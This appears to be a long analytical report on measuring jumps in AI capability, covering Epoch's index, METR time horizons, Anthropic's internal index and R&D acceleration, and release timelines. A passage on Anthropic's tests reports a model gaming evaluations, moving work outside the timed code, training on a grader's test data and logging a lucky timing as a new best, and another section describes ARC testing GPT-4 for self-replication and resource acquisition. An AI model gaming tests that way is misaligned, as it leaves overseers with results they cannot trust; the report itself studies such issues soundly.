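All five steps in the right-hand column are close to or larger than the biggest single-model step at the frontier. Anthropic made the last of the five in 73 days. The right-hand column matters more for a developer that relies on experience with its own models, because a developer can examine only its own systems in full. It can learn about rivals' models only from what rivals publish and from outside tests of the released products.

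### The steps between whole generations

The published index does not score models from before 2023, so it gives no direct figure for the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Epoch AI included some earlier models in a study of long-run trends. The closest to GPT-3 was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. It scored about 105, 21 points below GPT-4, with an uncertainty range from 80 to 112. The step from GPT-3 itself was probably larger, but this evidence is too weak to show whether it was larger than the 24-point step from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

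The step from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra was 16 points, two-thirds the size of the previous step. Epoch AI fixes GPT-5's score at 150 and gave Astra 166 in September 2026, compared with 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol. The step took only 13 months, so the gain was about 15 points a year, compared with 10 between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Epoch AI announced no higher overall score in the data insights it published between then and 18 November 2026.

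### What the steps are worth in compute

Ho and colleagues also estimated how ability rises with training compute when nothing else changes. They used three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained the different sizes within each family in the same way. Ability rose in proportion to the logarithm of compute:

C = k ln F + b

where F is training compute and b stands for the quality of the methods. The average value of k was 0.168. Tenfold compute therefore adds 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units, which is about 9 index points. The three families gave values of k from 0.12 to 0.20, so the gain could be anywhere from 7 to 11 points.

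On this basis, a developer still using GPT-4's methods would have needed about 420 times GPT-4's compute to gain 24 points. Across the range of k, that figure runs from 160 to 4,700. Epoch AI's 2026 table lists GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a speculative estimate about three times GPT-4's. Tripling the compute would account for only 4 or 5 of the 24 points. Most of the rest must have come from better methods, including reinforcement learning.

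GPT-4.5, by contrast, scored 11.8 points above GPT-4, about what its extra compute alone should have added. The same table puts it at 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 18 times GPT-4, which supports the larger estimates of its compute. That increase should add between 11 and 12 points with no improvement in methods. Nearly two years of better methods ought to have added more, so the index fits Ord's view that the extra pretraining brought less than expected. The evidence is not strong, because GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points and GPT-4.5 had no reasoning training, which produced much of the gain in other models of the time.

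### How METR fits a time horizon

Index points have no meaning outside the index. METR avoids this problem by measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans. It introduced the method in March 2025, in a paper led by Thomas Kwa.

METR collects tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times skilled people on them or estimates how long they would take. It then has each model attempt the tasks many times. For each model, it fits a curve that gives the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*:

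P(success) = σ(β (ln h − ln t))

Here β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR also reports a shorter 80 per cent horizon. For example, if each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.7, the 80 per cent horizon is about a quarter of the 50 per cent one.

The horizon measures task length by how long people take, not how long the model works, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes. Nor can such a model necessarily do everything a person does in two hours, because the tasks come from a few technical fields and have clear definitions of success.

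This formula has the same form as the index's, but uses the logarithm of human time instead of a fitted difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical study of METR's chart, treats both as item response theory models. It compares METR's approach with the Lexile framework, which puts readers' ability and the difficulty of texts on one scale. Epoch AI does not tie its scores to an outside quantity, so it can combine many kinds of benchmarks, but the scores are harder to interpret.

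The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between index ability and the logarithm of the horizon, using about 60 per cent of the models METR had tested. The line explained 85 per cent of the variation in the remaining models, and about 4.5 index points on it correspond to a doubling of the horizon.

### Horizons from GPT-2 to GPT-5

The table uses METR's original 2025 measurements, as Epoch AI's trend study reproduces them, for OpenAI's models. Index steps are between the same versions.

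| Model | 50% horizon | Multiple | Index step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | – | – |
| GPT-3 | 9 seconds | about 4 | – |
| GPT-4 | 5.4 minutes | 36 | – |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 9.2 minutes | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| o1-preview | 22 minutes | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 1.8 | 6.9 |
| o3 | 91 minutes | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 1.5 | 2.9 |

METR's estimate for GPT-2 is very rough, with a range that starts at zero, so the first multiple means little. Epoch AI considers the 36-fold gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and the 25-fold gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 consistent with the long-term trend. The horizon doubled 5.2 times in the 33 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 4.6 times in the 29 months from GPT-4 to GPT-5, or roughly once every six months in both cases.

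The second gain again divides into smaller steps when the intermediate models are included. No release multiplied the horizon by more than 2.4, and GPT-5 multiplied it by the least. The largest steps differ between the two measures. On the index, o3 was a smaller step than o1, but it lengthened the horizon more. However, METR's range is 46 to 163 minutes for o3 and 67 to 271 minutes for GPT-5, so the horizon estimates are too uncertain to rank these steps with any confidence.

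### The 2026 readings and the 16-hour limit

*Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 update, revised the tasks and greatly changed the size of the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. GPT-4's horizon fell to 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's rose to 214 minutes, so the gain between them went from 25-fold to about 60-fold. In March METR corrected a modelling assumption, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20 per cent, but the gain would still be close to 50-fold. The step had seemed somewhat smaller than the one before it, but that depended on the original set of tasks.

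METR's January table gave Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. METR later estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. In the January table, horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic later estimated a doubling time of about four months.

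METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The fitted curve needs both successes and failures to show where the chance of success crosses 50 per cent. A very strong model completes most of the tasks and has few long ones left to fail, so the estimate depends on a handful of tasks or on extending the curve past the end of the data. The problem was already visible in the 2025 measurements. The top of METR's range was 4 times the bottom for GPT-4 and 11 times the bottom for Claude Opus 4.5, whose range ran from under two hours to more than 20.

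The index suggests that the newest models are well past this limit. On the line Ho and colleagues fitted, Astra's 16-point lead over GPT-5 corresponds to a horizon about 12 times as long, or 27 to 42 hours depending on the METR figure used for GPT-5. This estimate extends the line far beyond the models they fitted it to, so it is no substitute for a measurement. Because of the limit, developers can no longer use METR's current tasks to tell whether their next model is a small step or a large one.

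### The speed-up in 2024

Epoch AI's trend study found that the best index score began to rise almost twice as fast in 2024. Epoch used the 17 models that had set a record, out of 149 released between December 2021 and December 2025. It fitted two straight lines that met at a single breakpoint and tested 5,000 possible dates for it, of which 8 April 2024 gave the smallest errors. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, a ratio of 1.85.

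Two lines always fit better than one, so the researchers also used two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. Both favoured the version with a breakpoint, with an evidence ratio of 13.5 to 1 on one of them, the AIC. When the researchers repeated the comparison on new samples drawn from the record-setting models, the AIC favoured the breakpoint 90 per cent of the time and the stricter criterion about 80 per cent.

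The size and date of the change are much less certain. Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for the slope ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and its range for the breakpoint from March 2023 to August 2024. The earlier slope depends partly on scores for models from before 2023, which are very imprecise. Epoch AI also did not test a smooth exponential curve, on which progress would speed up continuously with no breakpoint.

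Ho and colleagues found a similar change in April 2024, with a slope ratio of 1.95. When they ran their method on artificial data in which progress never sped up, it reported an acceleration 38 per cent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 per cent depending on the conditions. They recommend the method for flagging possible accelerations that need further study. Their result is not independent of Epoch AI's, since both use the index method and largely the same scores.

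METR's time horizons are a partly separate check on the Epoch Capabilities Index, because METR ran its own tasks. Its researchers saw a possible change in 2024, when the horizon went from doubling every seven months to doubling every four. Epoch AI fitted the same data and estimated a 40 per cent acceleration in October 2024.

In the table of leaders, progress remained faster than before after the two large steps of late 2024. From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet the frontier rose 3.3 points a year, a slow rate partly because GPT-4 had been so far ahead of its rivals. From June to December 2024 it rose 26 points a year. After o1 the rate settled at about 14, still well above the 8.3 that Epoch AI found for the years up to early 2024. Reasoning models therefore brought both a burst of progress and a faster rate that continued after it. From GPT-5 to Astra the rate was 15 points a year, with no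 sign of a return to the earlier pace.

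## Laboratories' own measurements of their jumps

Developers can measure their models in ways that outsiders cannot. They have unpublished test questions, can score a model months before its public release, and can watch its loss during training. As public benchmarks saturate, these private measurements have become some of the best evidence about the newest models, although readers have to take much of it on trust. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a record of how fast their own models were improving, with Anthropic using test scores and OpenAI using loss.

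### Anthropic's copy of the Epoch index

Anthropic introduced its measure, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as a striking leap over its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model's test report, describes how the company took Epoch AI's method of fitting one score per model from many benchmarks and added its own data.

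AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. Epoch AI's index had just over 50 benchmarks in mid-2026. Only a few models and tests appear in both the public and the internal data, so the link between them is weak. Anthropic warns that AECI scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's. Anyone can run the method on public scores, but the results will differ from Anthropic's.

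To look for a speed-up, Anthropic took the best-scoring configuration of each of its models, dropped any model that did not beat all its earlier ones, and plotted the rest against time. It then fitted two straight lines that met at a breakpoint, as Epoch AI's trend study had done, and divided the later slope by the earlier one to get a slope ratio. Epoch AI had searched thousands of dates for the best breakpoint, but Anthropic simply tried three, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The ratios ran from 1.86 to 4.3. Anthropic's chart gives these slopes for the two extremes:

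| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The earlier slope hardly changes between the rows. The later slope more than doubles because it depends on fewer models. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, it depends almost entirely on two scores from models released two months apart, so an error of two points in either score would change the slope by about 12 points a year.

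Mythos Preview's own score is also uncertain, because most of the benchmarks in the data are too easy to measure it precisely. Anthropic estimated the error by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80 per cent of the benchmarks. This shows how much the score depends on which tests are in the pool, but it cannot reveal a bias that the whole pool shares. Anthropic worried most about such a bias, because it had kept the mix of tests that its teams already tracked, and another reasonable selection could have given more or less weight to Mythos Preview's strengths. A company tends to build tests for the skills it is trying to improve, so its own mix may well make its progress look faster than a neutral one would.

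Anthropic is not entirely consistent about how well the result held up. It reports that the slope ratio stayed relatively stable when it removed groups of benchmarks and models, but says in its conclusion that the size of the bend varied significantly when it changed the data and the method. The 1.86 figure deserves more weight than the 4.3 because it draws on more models.

### About five months ahead of the trend

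In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared the jump with its earlier trend. It fitted a line to the scores of the eight models that had advanced its frontier up to Opus 4.6. The line rose 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview sat about 5.8 points above it. That gap equals about five months of progress, so on the old trend Anthropic would have reached Mythos Preview's score in September 2026 instead of April.

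The step from Opus 4.6 was roughly 8 points, 5.8 plus the roughly 2 that two months of ordinary progress would have added. Anthropic therefore made about seven months of progress at the old rate in two months.

The two system cards give slightly different sizes for the jump. If scores had risen at 67.4 points a year for the two months between the announcements, Mythos Preview would have been almost 9 points above the old trend, which is six or seven months ahead of it. Anthropic may have refitted the index or dated the models differently. The choice of date matters a great deal over such a short interval, and Anthropic put an early version of Mythos Preview into internal use on 24 February but did not announce the model until 7 April.

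A single high score can mean that progress has sped up, or that it jumped once and will continue at the old pace. Anthropic said it did not know which. Opus 4.7 is some evidence for a one-off jump, since it scored only about 1 point above the old trend line, within the margin of error. Outside commentators pointed out that Mythos Preview reportedly belonged to a new class of model, larger than Opus, and that adding a larger class would produce a single gain from size. The forum estimates of training compute fit this explanation. They put Mythos Preview at 3 to 9 times the compute of Claude Opus 4, which would add 4 to 9 index points at Ho and colleagues' rate of about 9 points for a tenfold increase. But the compute figures are guesses, and Opus 4.6 may not have used the same amount as Opus 4.

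Opus 4.7 is weaker evidence about whether Mythos Preview had begun to speed up Anthropic's research. Staff had used Mythos Preview for only seven weeks before Opus 4.7 came out, so it could have contributed little to the newer release.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, doubted that the jump was as large as it looked. He used a Claude model to convert Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's public scale, where the jump looked less impressive. But at least one converted score, for Claude 3 Opus, does not match the public figure, so the conversion is weak evidence. Even a perfect conversion would not invalidate the internal comparison, because Anthropic scored Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on the same scale.

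### A larger jump in hacking than elsewhere

One score per model can hide a much larger gain in one field. The system card gives separate results for the old and new models on several tests:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproducing known flaws in real software | 67% | 83% |
| Building a compiler: share of complex tests passed | 66% | 77% |
| Questions about virology with images | 0.48 | 0.57 |
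| Two long virology tasks | 0.79 and 0.91 | 0.81 and 0.94 |
| Speeding up the training of a language model | 34-fold | 52-fold |

In log-odds, which allow for different starting points, the gain was 0.88 on CyberGym, 0.56 on the compiler test, and less than 0.5 on each of the virology tests. The comparison is rough because the tests differ in kind, but it suggests that ability rose more in cybersecurity than elsewhere.

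Some of Mythos Preview's other gains look ordinary compared with the previous step. On the task of speeding up model training, Claude Opus 4.5 achieved a 17-fold improvement. Opus 4.6 doubled that result, and Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6 by half. On the compiler test, Opus 4.6 scored slightly below Opus 4.5.

The clearest jump was in writing exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to take control of a machine. Anthropic had worked with Mozilla to find flaws in Firefox 147, and Opus 4.6 had turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic then turned this into a formal test with 50 categories of crash and five attempts at each, in a setup without some of the browser's normal defences. Mythos Preview succeeded reliably, but nearly all its successes used the same two flaws, so Anthropic ran the test again without them. Across the tests,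 Mythos Preview used four distinct flaws to run its own code, while Opus 4.6 could use one, unreliably.

The earlier model almost never did something dangerous that the later one, five months ahead on the general index, did reliably. The two models came from the same company, two months apart. A developer judging the step by AECI alone would have seen a large but not extraordinary gain. Anthropic learned about the change because it tested for that specific skill.

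Developers also have to check that a high score reflects the ability they meant to test. On the training speed-up task, Mythos Preview moved all the work into a function that ran outside the timed part of the program. In a forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic had not seen either trick in these tests before. It excluded the affected runs and had people check the best results. Outsiders see only the final figures, so they depend on the company having caught every such case.

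### Why Anthropic credited its own researchers

The cause of the jump matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI roughly doubles the pace of AI progress. Beyond that point, each model could help build the next one faster, and the steps could get larger with less time to study them. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but it was less confident in this than for any earlier model.

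Anthropic's most direct evidence came from interviews with staff who had produced the advances behind the jump. They said that the AI models available at the time had given them no significant help. Anthropic said this was the evidence it could least substantiate publicly, because the details would help competitors, but it gave external reviewers more detail.

It also pointed out that any help from AI in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the bend in the index's trend does not show how much Mythos Preview will contribute to its successors. This is correct, but it is a reason to leave the question open and does not show that people were responsible for the bend.

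Anthropic also looked into early reports that the model had made major research contributions by itself, and found that the contributions were smaller than reported. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged that it had followed up only positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

Anthropic's remaining argument was that faster work by researchers does not speed up progress by the same amount, because new ideas also need compute for testing at scale. Its technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, though their answers varied widely and this figure is the geometric mean. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times as much uplift as staff had reported. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI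 safety researcher, thought a fourfold gain in labour would already speed up progress about 1.75-fold.

To compare these estimates, suppose that a *U*-fold gain in productivity speeds up progress by a factor of *U* to the power *e*. If doubling the speed of progress takes a 40-fold gain, *e* is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain speeds up progress only 1.3-fold. Greenblatt's estimate implies an *e* of about 0.4, so a gain of less than sixfold would double the speed. Neither value comes from a direct measurement.

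The productivity figure is also weak. According to the Opus 4.7 system card, it came from an informal, opt-in Slack poll of Anthropic staff that drew 130 responses. Respondents picked from fixed options, and the question gave a 1.25-fold gain as an example, which could have influenced their answers. In a May review, METR (2026) raised similar objections to the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It found that the survey had little value as evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and it cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

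Anthropic relied most on a judgement it could not fully document. Staff had used Mythos Preview extensively, and it did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. For example, after it had finished improving a program's speed, the model ran about 160 more experiments. Most repeated identical code in search of a lucky timing, and the model recorded one of those timings as a new best. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50 per cent chance of doing so with three months of work on the tools around it.

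### An outside check on the index

Anthropic continued to publish estimates with its later models. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5-fold, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports an estimate of 1.7-fold in the card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model.

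In November, the outside evaluator METR published its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October, examining internal test scores, training compute, headcount and surveys, and held about fifteen interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

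METR estimated that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also judged more broadly that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It called this judgement highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

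The estimate is close to the 1.86 that Anthropic calculated in April using a breakpoint about a month later. Seven months of additional models therefore support the lower end of Anthropic's April range but not the 4.3. They also make it less likely that Mythos Preview was a one-off jump, because a return to the old pace would have lowered the later slope as more models appeared.

This conclusion depends on models that nobody outside Anthropic can use. METR's figure was higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it included these newer models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR calls them Model 2, which finished training in July; Model 3, which finished in August or September; and Model 4, which finished in September or October. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at released models could still argue that Mythos Preview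 was a step up and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same.

METR's estimate also depends on how the analysis is done. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods, according to Bot Mutiny, and fell to 1.4 when METR included every developer's models. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The 1.4 fits better with Epoch AI's public index, on which the best score from any company rose about 14 points a year after o1 and 15 between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic was behind the leaders for part of METR's baseline period, and a company that starts behind can improve faster than the frontier by catching up. METR lists an unusually low early growth rate and the index's focus on tasks with easily checked results among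 the reasons its estimate might be too high.

METR also had reasons to think its estimate might be too low. Some growth rates had risen again recently, more automation could speed up research further, and AECI had at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. This is compatible with Anthropic's April account, which concerned the research behind Mythos Preview. The attribution is much less certain than the speed-up. Staff who used the most capable internal model now reported being about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. With the two values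 of *e* above, a 12-fold gain would make progress 1.6 to 2.7 times as fast, so the polls cannot narrow METR's range.

If Anthropic's models now improve twice as fast, spending six months studying a model means forgoing as much progress as spending a year did before. METR's assessment took eleven weeks, and during that time Anthropic finished training at least one more model and probably two.

### What Anthropic withheld

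Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's full report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR disclosed the cuts and described the type of evidence removed, but readers cannot check whether they would have drawn the same conclusion from it. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

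Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. His argument has some force, since publishing ways to speed up progress would leave the whole industry less time to study each new generation of models. But the same argument applies to any developer whose progress speeds up, so the public would tend to get the least detail when it most needed it.

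*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below twofold. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the speed-up might plausibly exceed 2, although it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public wording was accurate, but readers could not tell from it whether the speed-up was 1.2 or 1.97, a difference that matters for a threshold set at 2.

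METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that Anthropic's public report "overall understates" the acceleration of its AI development. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had reasons to look fast to investors and careful to regulators. It is therefore hard to say which way commercial interest would bias its figures.

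### OpenAI's record of loss

OpenAI's record has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The November 2026 essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, traces progress by how well the company's pretrained models predict text. Their prediction error, or loss, doesn't depend on anyone choosing the right tasks. Unlike a benchmark score, it doesn't saturate, because it can approach its floor without reaching it.

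Small improvements in loss compound over the length of a text. If a model's log-perplexity falls by 0.05, the probability it gives to the correct next token rises by only about 5 per cent on average, but the probability it gives to a whole 100-token passage rises about 150-fold. This is consistent with Pachocki's expectation that ever smaller drops in loss will accompany ever larger gains in ability, but does not prove it, because a model can give a passage a higher probability without gaining a new skill.

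The most serious objection is still Mowshowitz's point that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have about the same loss on OpenAI's own chart. On Epoch AI's index, they are about 28 points apart, more than the entire gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Anthropic's index would have shown a gain of that kind, but not how much of it came from a better pretrained model and how much from later training.

Loss would have a practical advantage over AECI as the basis for the shared limit on development that Pachocki proposed, because a developer can forecast it from much smaller models, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. A company could therefore know before training whether a planned model would cross the limit. It can calculate a model's AECI only after training and testing it.

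However, a limit on loss alone would have allowed every step that OpenAI took from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. It would also encourage companies to move effort from pretraining into reinforcement learning, where the limit would not apply. An agreement would have to cover post-training separately, perhaps with test scores or a cap on compute.

Companies would also need a common unit. OpenAI's figure of 0.91 for GPT-4 is a loss per token on the company's own code. If those tokens averaged four bytes, it would equal 0.33 bits per byte. A rival whose model predicted the same code equally well, but whose tokens averaged five bytes, would report a loss of about 1.14 and look much worse. Using bits per byte, as Mustafa Suleyman suggested, would remove this problem, but companies would still have to agree on a text. Competitors can't run their models on OpenAI's private code, and any text that everyone can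 use may end up in somebody's training data.

Outside evaluators could avoid both problems by measuring every company's models on text that the evaluators had kept secret. But they would need access to each model as it was at the end of pretraining, because post-training changes the probabilities a model assigns to ordinary text. Companies do not normally release frontier models in that form.

OpenAI also publishes data on how fast its research is moving. It sees evidence that writing code and running experiments are both speeding up, but cautions that these figures are easy to collect and hard to interpret, since the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottleneck. Compute also limits progress. Anthropic made much the same argument in April when it explained why a fourfold gain in productivity did not mean a doubling of progress. Seven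 months later, METR judged that the pace had probably doubled.

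## Time between training, testing and release

Release dates are a poor guide to how much time a developer leaves for assessments such as METR's. People can use and test a model as soon as its training ends, which may be months before the public hears of it. The table gives the most useful dates for reasonably well-documented models, with a dash where no reliable date is available.

| Model | Training ended | First outside testing | Release | Next major model |
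|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Before February 2019 | Partners had the full model by May 2019 | February 2019 (smallest size) to November 2019 (full size) | GPT-3, 15 months after the first size |
| GPT-3 | Before June 2020 | Private beta, June 2020 | Open sign-up from November 2021 | GPT-4, 33 months after the beta began |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | August 2022 | March 2023 | GPT-5, 29 months |
| o3 | – | Applications opened December 2024 | April 2025 | GPT-5, 4 months |
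| Claude Mythos Preview | Early version by February 2026 | – | April 2026, partners only | Claude Opus 4.7, 9 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | September 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 11 weeks |

Only GPT-4 has a known month in every column. The last column overstates the time for learning, because a developer starts training the next model well before releasing it.

### GPT-2's release in four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but published only a version with about 8 per cent of the full model's parameters. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that OpenAI withheld the full model because people might use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text on a large scale. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. In an update that May, it called the approach staged release, which means publishing a family of models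 gradually so that people can assess each one and the effects of publishing it. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes the time between stages as a chance to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew.

| Stage (2019) | Parameters | Step in size | Credibility of its text (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – | – |
| May | 355 million | 2.9 times | 6.07 |
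| August | 774 million | 2.2 times | 6.72 |
| November | 1,558 million | 2.0 times | 6.91 |

Researchers at Cornell University, one of four institutions that studied the larger versions of GPT-2 for OpenAI, surveyed readers on whether its articles were credible. In August, OpenAI reported that 72 per cent of one group found them credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*. Software for detecting machine-written text was right about 90 to 95 per cent of the time, but OpenAI thought a working system would need at least 99.9 per cent accuracy. By November, researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

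Credibility rose 0.65 points between the 355-million-parameter and 774-million-parameter models but only 0.19 points between the 774-million-parameter model and the largest. OpenAI wrote that this small increase made it more inclined to publish the largest model. This is close to what supporters of small steps want developers to do, which is to measure an effect at each size and use the trend to decide about the next.

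OpenAI had trained all four sizes of GPT-2 before it published the first, so the staged release affected only what the public could use. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model five times as large. OpenAI kept to its plan in November, partly to give the field an example of a complete staged release. It had written in August that a partner's findings, or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model, could change the plan, but it did not specify how serious either would have to be.

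According to MIT Technology Review, some researchers thought the staged release was a smart precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a study of release methods, found no standard length for the stages and noted that substantial research on social effects generally takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Developers can also lose control of the schedule if a model leaks. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only on hosted servers, but the model leaked 12 days later.

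### GPT-3's waiting list

OpenAI restricted who could use GPT-3 rather than which size of the model they could use. On 11 June 2020 it opened a private beta of its API, a service that lets customers' software send text to a model running on OpenAI's computers. Customers had to pass a review before their applications went live. OpenAI (2020) wrote that it could not anticipate every consequence of the technology, and that it could cut off harmful uses of an API but could not recall a published model. It also said it wanted revenue to pay for its research.

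The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) described the API's beta as a free two-month trial, but the waiting list lasted 17 months. OpenAI (2021) attributed the end of the waiting list in November 2021 to its progress on safeguards, including models that followed instructions better, a free content filter and ways to monitor misuse.

The restrictions gave OpenAI time to improve its safeguards, but tens of thousands of developers were already using the API when the waiting list ended. Three months into the beta, OpenAI had also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products. Academic researchers had less access. OpenAI began its research programme with a very limited number of them, although it had tens of thousands of applicants.

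### Seven months with GPT-4

GPT-4 has the best-documented period between training and release. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* states that the model finished training in August 2022. That month, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, to look for dangerous or unwanted behaviour. It retrained the model in response to their findings, added safeguards and tested again, then released GPT-4 in March 2023. OpenAI (2023) says the safety work took six months.

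The model changed a good deal during this time. OpenAI used data from earlier models, including ChatGPT, to train GPT-4 to invent fewer facts. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so some of this work probably happened after GPT-4 officially finished training in August. August was therefore most likely the end of pretraining, and the experts were testing a model that was still changing.

The most safety-relevant test of GPT-4 covered only early versions of the model. OpenAI asked the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, to check whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and acquire money and other resources without help. ARC gave the model a simple program for running code and delegating tasks to copies of itself, and found it ineffective at both. ARC could not train the model further for the test. The released version had a longer context length (the amount of text a model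 can take in at once) and solved some problems better, and OpenAI acknowledged that both differences were relevant to the weaknesses ARC had seen. It wrote that ARC would need to test the final version before anyone could reliably judge these abilities. The seven months between training and release were long enough for extensive testing, but nobody repeated this test on the released version.

OpenAI also studied how the release might affect its competitors. It worried about a race in which companies would lower their safety standards, and gave this as one reason for spending six months on safety. It then asked forecasters with strong track records how to reduce the risk. They predicted that it would help to wait another six months and to publicise the launch less than GPT-3's. OpenAI did not say whether the forecast changed its plans. When GPT-4 came out, OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape"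 as one reason for withholding details of the model's size and training.

### Testing time at OpenAI in 2025

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. The story relied on eight people, whom TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) describes as a mix of staff and outside testers. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some evaluators had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, and that one current tester called the change "reckless". Investing.com's summary of the story, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), adds that the company was devoting fewer resources to reducing risks.

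Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The Decoder reports that OpenAI pointed to automated tests, which take less time. When Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson directed the publication to OpenAI's updated safety framework. OpenAI did not deny in any of these replies that testing had become shorter.

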